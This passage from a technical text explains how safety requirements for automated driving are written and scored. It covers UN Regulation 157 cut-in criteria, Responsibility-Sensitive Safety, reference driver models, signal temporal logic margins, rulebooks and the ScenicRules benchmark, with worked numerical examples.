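A driver may sometimes have good reason to breach even a well-written requirement. For example, briefly moving closer to the car ahead to avoid braking hard reduces a safety margin but is not necessarily bad driving. Myers and Saigol therefore use two kinds of rule in MUSICC: prescriptive rules, which must never be broken, and risk-based rules, which assign each breach a severity and allow breaches only rarely. The regulator decides how rare they must be. The table shows how Myers and Saigol apply the two kinds to their five criteria.

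| Criterion | Kind of rule | Scoring of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive | Any collision is a fail if the other road users behaved reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based | Depends on how severe the collision is |
| Obey traffic rules | Both | A breach is a fail if the others behaved reasonably; otherwise it gets a severity level |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based | Severity level, always lower than for a collision |
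| Be considerate to other road users | Risk-based | Severity level |

A single breach of a prescriptive rule fails the whole driving system, because Myers and Saigol regard it as evidence of a design flaw. A risk-based rule instead gives each run a severity level, such as one of the four in the safety standard ISO 26262, which range from cosmetic damage to life-threatening injury. The system can fail only on the combined levels from many runs, so a run can go badly without producing a fail. Each event counts towards the limit for its own level and for every less severe level. Otherwise, a vehicle about to exceed its limit for reduced margins could improve its score by crashing.

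The second criterion allows for situations in which a good driver might still crash. One example of caution is that drivers usually avoid stopping on a bend with poor visibility, although anyone coming round the bend has a duty not to hit them. It is hard to write a yes-or-no rule for caution, because driving more slowly always reduces the risk, but the vehicle has to make progress at some point.

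Prescriptive rules work only if a correct response exists everywhere in the logical scenario's parameter ranges. If the ranges include a cut-in so close that no vehicle could stop in time, every policy will fail the "no collisions" rule there, and the tester will learn nothing from the failure. Two of the five criteria also depend on whether the other road users behaved reasonably. The tester therefore needs to define avoidable collisions and reasonable behaviour before applying the criteria.

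### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. For cut-ins, it draws the line with a formula. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > *v*_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v*_rel is the closing speed and TTC is the time to collision at the moment when the other car intrudes into the lane. The formula corresponds to a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the wait, the gap shrinks by 0.35 × *v*_rel. Braking takes another *v*_rel²/12 before the speeds match. Dividing the sum of the two distances by *v*_rel gives the threshold.

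At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A cut-in at 15 metres leaves 1.5 seconds, so the system must avoid a collision. A cut-in at 10 metres leaves 1 second, so this rule does not require the system to avoid a collision.

| Closing speed | Threshold | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
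| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The formula has three conditions. The other car must keep a constant forward speed below that of the vehicle under test. Intrusion occurs when the outer edge of the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

The visibility condition excludes cut-ins in which the car moves sideways quickly, however large the gap. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move about 1.15 metres sideways to reach the point of intrusion. If it moves faster than 1.6 m/s, it arrives in less than 0.72 seconds and the rule does not apply. The logical scenario for the motorway cut-in includes sideways speeds of up to 2 m/s, so some of its concrete scenarios fall outside the rule even though a collision is easy to avoid.

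Even in those cases, a general clause of the regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another one. The system also must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy because the conditions of the cut-in rule are not met. The tester still needs a numerical requirement for cases outside the formula, such as a limit on impact speed. In the 10-metre cut-in, a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² hits the other car with a speed difference of 4.7 m/s instead of 10 m/s. A requirement could set 4.7 m/s as the maximum.

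Scenarios with unavoidable collisions therefore belong in the database too, but with a different requirement. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a guide from the French transport ministry, quotes UN guidance that the catalogue should include foreseeable unsafe behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or suddenly crossing the road, although the system won't be able to avoid every collision.

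Avoidability can also be defined by physics alone, without a fixed standard for reactions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tests only "potentially safe" scenarios, in which every vehicle has at least one safe way to drive, so if the vehicle under test causes an incident, its policy is at fault.

Li and colleagues calculate stopping and clearing distances to find scenarios where a safe choice exists but is hard to make. Suppose a vehicle approaches a junction at 10 m/s and has to give way (the numbers are illustrative). If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it has to decide at least that far before the junction. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s² from there, it clears a junction 10 metres wide in 1.6 seconds, during which a crossing car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. If the crossing car is more than 22 metres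 away and the road beyond the junction is free, the vehicle can safely go or stop. If the car is closer, the vehicle can no longer go safely, but it can still stop. Li and colleagues place the vehicles at this boundary.

Physical avoidability is a stricter standard than the cut-in formula. A vehicle that reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 7.3 metres to remove a speed difference of 10 m/s, so it could avoid the 10-metre cut-in that the formula excuses. Under the regulation's annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not. But the physical standard gives easier scenarios to a vehicle with poor brakes, because Li and colleagues base the calculation on the vehicles' measured braking and acceleration. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that every vehicle brakes at 6 m/s².

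### Reasonable behaviour as a distance

The other missing definition, of reasonable behaviour, is the subject of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Intel company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS defines basic driving principles mathematically. If all road users follow them, one can prove that no collision results, and if there is a crash, whoever broke the principles is responsible. The best-known part is the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle:

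*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½ *a* ρ² + (*v*_r + *a* ρ)² / (2 *b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2 *b*_max)

Here *v*_r is the speed of the rear vehicle, *v*_f is the speed of the front vehicle, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at *b*_max, while the rear vehicle accelerates at *a* during its response time and then brakes at only *b*_min. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

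In the motorway cut-in, *v*_r = 30 m/s and *v*_f = 25 m/s. With a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 7 m/s² for the front one, the safe distance under RSS is 22.5 + 0.6 + 82.7 − 44.6, or about 61 metres. The other car moved in with a gap of 24 metres, so it behaved unreasonably under RSS. The vehicle under test must still respond properly, and must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another one. The other car is responsible for a crash that happens despite a proper response.

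Whether the rule is practical depends on the parameters. If the rear vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², the safe distance rises from 61 to 102 metres, which few drivers keep on a busy motorway. The proof holds for either value, so it doesn't help choose between them. Myers and Saigol object instead that human drivers go further than RSS requires and act before somebody else's unreasonable behaviour becomes dangerous, which is why they have a second criterion. If a policy keeps its speed beside a car that looks likely to cut in, brakes properly when it does, and still hits it, the other car would be to blame under RSS, but the policy would still get a severity level for the collision in MUSICC.

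### What the reference drivers would have done

Regulation 157 sets a general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, and one of its annexes offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

The first, called performance model 1, detects a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

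To anticipate conflicts, performance model 2 checks whether the other car's present course will bring it into the vehicle's path. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for an uncomfortably short gap and one for an imminent crash. It brakes in proportion to these scores, gently at up to 4 m/s² for the first and at up to 6 m/s² for the second. The formula for the first score resembles the one for the RSS distance. In the motorway cut-in, the first score is 0 if the gap is well over 90 metres and reaches 1 at about 55 metres.

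Both models avoid a crash in that cut-in, but Model 2 brakes earlier. It detects the risk as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.75 seconds, and never gets closer than about 16 metres. Model 1's reaction time ends at 1.5 seconds, but it does not brake until 2.8 seconds, when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. It then brakes hard and gets as close as 7 metres.

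Two published comparisons found larger differences. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, compared the two models then in the regulation with RSS and with the Fuzzy Safety Model, which the researchers had designed themselves. The two regulation models and RSS either do nothing or brake fully. The Fuzzy Safety Model can also slow down gently in advance, and with this anticipation considerably fewer scenarios counted as unpreventable. It also classified real traffic data better than the other three, and it became performance model 2. The result about anticipation is easy to believe, since a driver who brakes earlier avoids more crashes. The ranking is weaker evidence because the researchers were judging their own model, and they used everyday motorway traffic, in which hardly anyone comes close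 to crashing.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two current models on near-crashes instead. They used 38 cut-ins from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, they replaced the human driver's braking with constant speed and let one of the models take over, while the other car repeated its recorded path.

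| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later (median) | 0.7 s earlier (median) |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash. Model 1 crashes in three of those 24 where model 2 does not. A tester who relies on model 1 would therefore call those three collisions unpreventable and excuse a policy for crashing where an ordinary driver had not. Model 2, by contrast, reacted more than two seconds before the human driver in five cases, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away. If it slows down for a harmless wobble and the other car then suddenly swerves in, it may avoid a crash that a careful human could not. The tester would then call the collision preventable, and the policy would have to be better than a careful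 and competent driver to pass.

The sample favours the human drivers, because it contains only cut-ins in which they avoided a crash by braking. Leaving out actual crashes probably made little difference, since only three of the researchers' original 685 events were crashes. They also left out cases in which the driver steered away, and braking alone may not have prevented a crash in some of those. However, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was no more careful than average and possibly less so. A model of a careful driver should do at least as well as these drivers, so its three crashes are hard to excuse.

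Their explanation is that model 1 ignores how fast the other car moves sideways. The three crashes all happened in fast lane changes. Because of the same weakness, the annex and the cut-in formula can give different results. Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s, the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, and the gap is 12 metres at the moment of intrusion. The formula requires the system to avoid the collision, because the gap is more than 11.8 metres. Model 1 starts to brake about 0.6 seconds after the intrusion. By then the gap has shrunk to less than 7 metres, and the model needs about 9.5 metres to match speeds, so it crashes. A tester should state in advance which standard takes precedence and, where the models give different results, report both. The annex is also less useful at motorway speeds. Its printed examples stop at 60 km/h, although the amendment described in WP.29's *UN R157*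 (2022) raised the top speed of these systems to 130 km/h.

### Does a reference driver force developers to copy it?

Myers and Saigol raise two objections to judging a policy against a reference driver. First, the regulator has to build a driving algorithm and then prove that it is good. Second, if a policy must not do worse than the reference in any scenario, the surest way for a developer to pass may be to imitate the reference, even if driving differently would be safer overall.

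The near-crash results support the first objection. The second depends on how the tester uses the reference. Regulation 157 uses the simulated driver only to classify collisions as preventable or unpreventable. The policy has to avoid the preventable ones, but it may do so by braking earlier, braking more gently or, where the rules allow it, steering away. For example, the policy that reacts to the motorway cut-in after 3.5 seconds gets within 2.7 metres of the other car. It drives very differently from both models and much worse, but it passes this part of the regulation because it doesn't crash. It would fail if the rule were "never get closer than the reference driver".

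That example also shows a drawback of the permissive approach, since most passengers would call such a run a near miss. The tester can catch it with a separate requirement that needs no reference driver, such as the 1-second limit on time to collision. Another reply, which Myers and Saigol hint at, is to compare results over a whole set of scenarios, so that a policy can do worse than the reference in some and make up for it in others. But good results in easy scenarios may then hide a dangerous weakness in one kind of situation.

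Olleja and colleagues argue instead that a driving system should never crash where a valid reference driver does not, and that in general it should brake neither earlier nor later than the reference. The objection about copying applies fully to the second condition. A policy that detects another car's indicator and eases off the throttle before that car has moved would brake too early by this standard. Early braking can surprise the driver behind, but a limit on unnecessary deceleration addresses that problem directly without fixing when the policy brakes. Reference drivers seem most defensible when used just to decide which collisions were preventable, and only if somebody has validated them on near-crashes like those in the test.

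### Legal duties and social norms

Shinde and colleagues separate legal duties, such as speed limits, signals and right of way, from norms like courtesy, predictability and defensive driving. Legal duties are written down, and a program can largely check them against the map and the state of the traffic lights. Norms are harder to specify. A policy that ignores them may break no law when it surprises the driver behind, but it creates hazards because other people can't predict what it will do.

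The legal requirements attached to a scenario depend on the country. Regulation 157 requires the system to obey the traffic rules wherever it operates, and the approval form lists the countries where the manufacturer has declared that the system complies with local rules. A cut-in recorded in Germany needs a different following-distance requirement to count as evidence for another country, even though the cars move in the same way.

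Engineers can turn some norms into thresholds. Most drivers would agree that it is rude to change lanes right in front of a faster car. In Regulation 157, the system should aim not to slow an approaching car at all. If traffic makes that unavoidable, it must not force the approaching car to brake at more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, and the distance between the two must never fall below what the system's own vehicle travels in 1 second. (The 0.4 seconds becomes 1.4 if the system had not seen the approaching car for at least a second beforehand.)

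Suppose the vehicle travels at 25 m/s and a car approaches in the next lane at 35 m/s. The approaching car closes 4 metres before it brakes and 16.7 metres while braking, and it must still be 25 metres behind afterwards, so the lane change needs a gap of about 46 metres. In an emergency manoeuvre towards the hard shoulder, the regulation permits braking of up to 3.7 m/s² and a remaining distance of half a second's travel, which reduces the gap to 30 metres. The regulation thus allows the vehicle to inconvenience others more when it has a better reason for changing lanes.

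Not every norm has such a number, and law and custom sometimes conflict. A policy trained on recorded human driving may have learned to exceed the speed limit slightly when everyone else does, which breaks the law but fits in with the surrounding traffic. If the requirements include both the speed limit and a rule against holding up traffic, no policy can satisfy them on a road where everyone speeds. In MUSICC's scheme, the speed limit would normally be prescriptive and consideration for others risk-based, so the speed limit takes priority. The opposite order can make sense, for example when a vehicle has to cross a solid line to make room for an ambulance. Whoever writes the scenario has to set these priorities in advance, and can use formal logic to state them unambiguously.

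## Measuring compliance

Once a tester has written the requirements, a program has to check every trace against them. Researchers often do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for recorded quantities such as speeds and distances. Given an STL formula and a trace, the program can calculate whether the trace meets the requirement and by how much. The tester then combines these results across moments, runs and requirements, and the method of combining them can change which of two policies looks better.

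### Requirements as formulas

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, which compares a recorded quantity with a constant, for example "gap ≥ 2 m". At each moment of a trace, a predicate is either true or false. The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" join predicates together, and temporal operators extend them over time. "Always", written G for "globally", requires a condition to hold at every moment of a time window. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at one moment or more. Two examples, with the windows in seconds:

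G[0, 10] (gap ≥ 2 m)

F[0, 3] (closing speed ≤ 0.5 m/s)

The first formula is true if the gap never falls below 2 metres during the first ten seconds. The second is true if the vehicle nearly matches the other car's speed at some point in the first three seconds. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. For example, a car must stay behind the stop line until the light is green.

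One operator can contain another, which makes it possible to write requirements about reactions. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, require a sensor to detect every visible obstacle within a set time *t*:

G (visible and not detected → F[0, *t*] (detected or no longer visible))

The arrow means "implies". Without the words "or no longer visible", the sensor would fail whenever a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van and straight back.

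The three requirements for the motorway cut-in look like this in STL, where *a* is the time of the lane change, *b* the time when the speeds match, and *T* the end of the run.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| No crash | G[0, *T*] (gap > 0 m) |
| No near miss | G[*a*, *b*] (time to collision ≥ 1 s) |
| Gap restored | G[*a* + 15, *T*] (headway ≥ 1.8 s) |

The limits of a window are normally fixed numbers, so the program has to find the lane change in the trace before it can evaluate the last two formulas. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which generates cut-ins and other dangerous manoeuvres, lets a limit refer directly to the moment when the manoeuvre begins.

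### From yes or no to a margin

A yes/no verdict gives no indication of how close the call was. STL therefore has a second, numerical reading, in which every part of a formula gets a number instead of "true" or "false":

- A predicate "quantity ≥ limit" gets the quantity minus the limit, and "quantity ≤ limit" gets the limit minus the quantity.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" takes the larger.
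- "Always" takes the smallest number in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of B's number and A's number with the sign reversed.

The number for the whole formula is the satisfaction margin, which is negative if the trace breaks the requirement.

In a cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 15 metres, a policy that starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds leaves a gap of 3.17 metres. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the delay and by another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.33 metres during braking. The table shows the run at half-second intervals, assuming the vehicle holds its speed once it matches the other car's.

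| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Number for "gap ≥ 2 m" | Number for "closing speed ≤ 0.5 m/s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.00 m | 10.0 m/s | +13.00 | −9.5 |
| 0.5 s | 10.07 m | 9.1 m/s | +8.07 | −8.6 |
| 1.0 s | 6.27 m | 6.1 m/s | +4.27 | −5.6 |
| 1.5 s | 3.97 m | 3.1 m/s | +1.97 | −2.6 |
| 2.0 s | 3.17 m | 0.1 m/s | +1.17 | +0.4 |
| 2.5 s | 3.17 m | 0 m/s | +1.17 | +0.5 |

For "always keep at least 2 metres", the program takes the smallest number in the fourth column, so the margin is +1.17 metres. For "eventually get the closing speed down to 0.5 m/s", it takes the largest number in the last column, so the margin is +0.5 m/s. If the tester had mistakenly written "always" in the second requirement, the margin would have been −9.5 m/s.

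Tuncali and colleagues explain that any trace that differs from the recorded one by less than the margin gets the same verdict. Here, any trace whose gap differs from the recorded gap by less than 1.17 metres at every moment also passes, but a run in fog might differ by more.

The margin also depends on which quantity the tester chose. In the same run, the policy passes comfortably on distance, but its margin on time to collision is only 0.03 seconds against a limit of 1 second. The time to collision is 1.15 seconds when braking begins. It then falls, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed, and reaches its lowest value of 1.03 seconds about one second into the run.

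If the two requirements are joined with "and", the program takes the smaller of 1.17 metres and 0.03 seconds as the combined margin, so the result depends on the units. If the log recorded time in milliseconds, the numbers would be 1.17 and 27, and the combined margin would come from the gap instead. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by dividing each number by a typical value of its quantity. With typical values of 10 metres and 1 second, the margins become 0.12 and 0.03. The division never changes a margin's sign, so it can't turn a pass into a fail, but it can change which requirement looks closest to failing. Reporting a separate margin for each requirement as well is safer.

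A margin also has a time attached, which helps engineers find the cause of a failure. In a small example by Tuncali and colleagues, a car with adaptive cruise control hits the car ahead at about time 4. The requirement is that the distance between them stay positive from time 5 onwards. The margin is −1.08, reached at time 5.24, and an engineer would start looking there. But the requirement doesn't cover earlier times, so the run would have passed despite the crash if the distance had become positive again before time 5.

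### Combining breaches within a run

The STL margin depends only on the worst moment of a run. A tester can instead measure the share of time in breach, or add up the size of the breach at each time step. Suppose the requirement is a gap of at least 2 metres, and two policies produce these traces, recorded every half second.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 4.0, 1.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.3, 1.8, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 |
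| Worst margin | −1.0 m | −0.4 m |
| Share of time in breach | 3 of 7 steps | 6 of 7 steps |
| Summed breaches | 1.7 m | 2.2 m |

Policy A gets very close once and then backs off, while policy B stays slightly too close. A is worse by the worst margin, but B is worse by the other two scores. The sum also doubles if the simulator records twice as many steps per second, so it should be multiplied by the step length, which gives 0.85 metre-seconds for A and 1.1 for B.

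Both orders are valid. The worst margin suits a limit meant to prevent a crash, because a crash can happen in a single moment. Time in breach suits habits such as tailgating, where the risk is that the car ahead could brake at any moment. As with thresholds, the tester has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

The same choice comes up for speed limits. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) discusses three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h limit: whether the car exceeded the limit, for how long, and that duration multiplied by the highest excess. Suppose one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 90 km/h for one second. Both cars get the same result on the first score, but the slower car does worse on the second (10 against 1) and the third (50 against 45). *ScenicRules*, a recent benchmark,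 instead squares the highest excess, which gives 25 for the slower car and 2,025 for the faster one. Most people would probably agree with this last ranking, since the force of a crash grows steeply with speed.

### Combining runs

The simplest score for a set of runs is the share that passed, but it depends heavily on how the tester chose the runs. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) tested a basic emergency braking system behind a car that brakes abruptly. The requirement was the RSS rule that a vehicle closer than the safe distance must brake at a set minimum rate or harder. In 70 runs spread evenly over the parameter ranges, the system broke the rule twice. In another 70, a search program looked for failures using the margins by which earlier runs had passed or failed, and the system broke the rule 11 times.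 The same system in the same scenario therefore passed 97% of the runs in the first set and 84% in the second.

The average margin over many runs is a worse measure than the share of runs passed, because it can hide violations. Three runs with margins of +10, +10 and −1 metres average +6.3 metres, although the third run broke the requirement. A tester who wants more detail than the share of runs passed can report the lowest margin, or the margin that 95% of the runs exceed.

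### Ranking requirements that conflict

Sometimes a policy can't meet every requirement. If an obstacle appears too close for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle can either hit it or cross a double solid line to avoid it. A count of breaches would be one in both cases. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for such cases at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook assigns a number to a trace, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. The rules also have an order of priority. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", so the vehicle should cross the line.

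Trace X is at least as good as trace Y if, for every rule on which X does worse, X does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules are ranked in a single list, the better trace is the one that does better on the most important rule where the two differ.

The order can also be partial. In one example, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible paths. Path *a* ends behind the obstacle, path *b* passes close to it within the lane, and paths *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, with *d* longer than *c*. "Don't get blocked" ranks highest and "keep the path short" lowest. "Stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" are in the middle, and neither ranks above the other. Under this rulebook, *b* is better than *a*, and *c* is better than *d*, which is better than *a*. But *b* and *c* are not comparable, so a policy may choose either. If the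 tester ranks staying in the lane above clearance, *b* becomes the best path, and the opposite ranking makes *c* the best.

Strict priority between rules can lead a vehicle to choose the more harmful collision. Censi and colleagues also describe a rulebook in which avoiding collisions that are the vehicle's own fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else caused. If there is an oncoming car in the other lane, the vehicle should then stay in its lane and hit the obstacle. That is reasonable in their example, but the same order would also rank a serious crash caused by somebody else as better than a light scrape caused by the vehicle, because any breach of the higher rule outweighs any amount of harm under the lower one. Ranking collisions by harm first, for instance by the kinetic energy transferred to people, avoids this.

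Many driving benchmarks use a weighted sum instead of a ranking. The choice can also affect which failures testers find. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained programs to create traffic in which the learned policy InterFuser breaks several requirements at once, on six roads in CARLA. They trained one program on an equally weighted sum of the objectives and the other with the objectives kept separate. The two were about equally effective in many cases, but separate objectives tended to produce more breaches and more varied scenarios, while the sum tended to produce more severe breaches.

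### ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores a run against a rulebook with a single number, the error value. Each rule has a weight of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the run breaks. In the paper's four-rule example, "no collision" ranks first with weight 2³ = 8, another rule ranks second with weight 2² = 4, and "right clearance" and a fourth rule tie for last with weight 2⁰ = 1 each. A run that breaks "no collision" and "right clearance" therefore has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

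The power-of-two weights preserve the ranking. A collision adds 8 to the error value, and breaking all three other rules adds only 6, so a run with a collision always scores worse than one without. But the error value does not depend on how badly the vehicle broke each rule, so a scrape in a car park and a crash at 100 km/h both add 8. Chang and colleagues rescale the error value so that 1 means the run broke every rule. An error value of 9 out of a possible 14 becomes 0.64.

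The benchmark by Chang and colleagues has 19 objectives, covering collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side of it, time to collision, slowing down for pedestrians and cyclists, clearance in several directions, the speed limit, lane keeping, reaching the goal, and comfort. Most have an STL formula, and each has a violation score that measures the size of the breach. The score for leaving the road adds the squared distance from the road to the area of the vehicle that is off it, because the area stops growing once the whole vehicle is off.

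There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank 19 rules, so the benchmark sorts them into seven groups, and users rank the groups. The default order starts with safety-critical rules, followed by rules about the structure of the road, and ends with progress and comfort. Users can change this order. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they may rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

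#### Agreement with human judgements

Chang and colleagues tested the rulebook on a public dataset of 92 scenarios, in which people had picked the better of two possible paths in each pair. The rulebook's choice matched the human preference in 80.9% of pairs (± 1.8). A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on the human choices, reached 82.3%, and an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree reached 78.4%. The typical annotator agreed with the overall human preference about 84% of the time, so there is little room for improvement.

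This is good evidence for the ranking of the higher groups, but no evidence for the progress and comfort rules, which Chang and colleagues had to leave out because of limits in the dataset. It also doesn't validate the pass/fail thresholds, since people can agree on which of two paths is better without agreeing that either is acceptable.

When Chang and colleagues tuned the order of the groups to each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%. Their conclusion that people's priorities depend on context is plausible, but choosing the best-fitting order for each scenario would raise agreement even if the differences were noise. A more convincing example is their case of pedestrians walking up close to the vehicle. The default rulebook ranked swerving to gain distance above holding course, while most people preferred the vehicle to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

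They also tested how much the exact wording of a rule matters. Scoring clearance by summed breaches instead of the worst breach changed the rulebook's choice in just six pairs, so disagreements like the one between policies A and B above may be uncommon in practice. Changing the rule on the correct side of the road had a larger effect. The original rule applies to the whole vehicle. They applied it only to the vehicle's centre point, so a car could comply with nearly half its width over the line. This changed the choice in 69 pairs and lowered agreement by about two percentage points.

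#### How the tested agents failed

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. A program chose the common ones from several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination it left out resembles one it kept. The near-accidents come from collision reports that companies testing automated vehicles filed in California. A language model turned each report into scenario code, and a person usually made minor corrections.

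Chang and colleagues used the simulator MetaDrive to test a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent drove every scenario 30 times while a search program varied the parameters to find breaches. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule, and the average error value on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Scenarios | Rule-based: runs with a breach | Rule-based: error value | Learned: runs with a breach | Learned: error value |
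|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The percentages count every run that breaks any rule, however minor, and the search program was designed to find breaches, so they should not be read as crash rates. In the common scenarios with vehicles only, the learned policy broke a rule far more often than the planner, yet their error values are almost equal, which suggests that many of the policy's additional breaches concerned low-ranked rules. Testing only the common scenarios would have favoured the planner, but in the near-accidents the learned policy did better on both scores, with about half the planner's error value or less.

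An average error value also does not show what went wrong. In one scenario, the tested vehicle drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one run it failed to give way and crashed. In another it swerved and avoided the crash, but left the road and crossed to the wrong side. Both runs count as failures but would need different fixes, so a report should list the broken rules next to the score. Both agents are simple compared with current driving systems, and the results are more informative about the benchmark than about learned driving in general.

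### Requirements that never applied

A formula "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, so if a requirement concerns what the vehicle does after a cut-in and no cut-in takes place, the run passes. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. Suppose a tester runs 100 cut-in scenarios, and in 60 of them the other car never gets in front of the vehicle. The policy breaks the requirement in 10 of the remaining 40 runs. It has then passed 90% of all runs, but only 75% of those in which the requirement applied.

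Margins can make the problem worse. Under the rule "if a car is within 20 metres, brake", a run in which the nearest car stays 100 metres away throughout gets a margin of +80, even though the policy never had to brake. If the event that opens a time window never happens, the window is empty, and Zeng and colleagues assign an "always" formula a margin of plus infinity. Their program stores this as a large constant, so a few such runs would badly distort any average.

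A program can detect vacuous passes. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) replace "A implies B" with "A never happens" over the same period and evaluate the new formula on the trace. If the trace satisfies it, the original pass was vacuous. The tester can then count the run as "not applicable", separately from passes and fails.

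Some requirements depend on how other road users behave. Tuncali and colleagues note that "never collide" is too strict if a search program steers other cars into the vehicle. A common solution is a contract, which requires the vehicle to keep its guarantee throughout a run if the other road users keep to certain assumptions throughout. Molin and colleagues point out a flaw. Suppose the vehicle follows too closely at 3 seconds, and at 8 seconds the car ahead brakes harder than the contract assumes. Because the assumption did not hold throughout, the contract counts as satisfied, although the vehicle broke its guarantee five seconds before the car ahead broke the assumption. Their improved formula excuses a breach only if another road user broke the assumption within a set time before it. With a limit of 2 seconds, this run fails.

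### Errors in the formula

A formula can also be wrong in itself. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to translate this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them wrote:

F[0, 30] (speed > 100 → G[0, 20] (speed > 100))

The arrow should have been "and". As written, the formula is true for every possible trace, even that of a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy "eventually". If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is also above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start.

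To find out how common such errors are, Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 requirements that 30 people from a university and from industry had written with a graphical tool. They found logical problems in 19 (22%). Five were always true or impossible to satisfy, nine contained a redundant part, and five had a part that made no difference to the result. The other 68 may still contain mistakes, since a logic checker cannot check whether a formula expresses what its author meant. For example, someone might write the third cut-in requirement as F[*a*, *a* + 15] (headway ≥ 1.8 s). This formula has none of these logical problems, but a policy would satisfy it by restoring the gap for a twentieth of a second and then closing up again.

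Asking a colleague to read the formula may not help much. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether sets of STL formulas would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the formulas, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. The game is very different from driving, and many participants had no background in formal methods, but the same tendency could let invalid formulas through a safety review. A more reliable check is to run every formula on a few traces whose correct verdict is obvious, including at least one that should fail.

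### Complying by standing still

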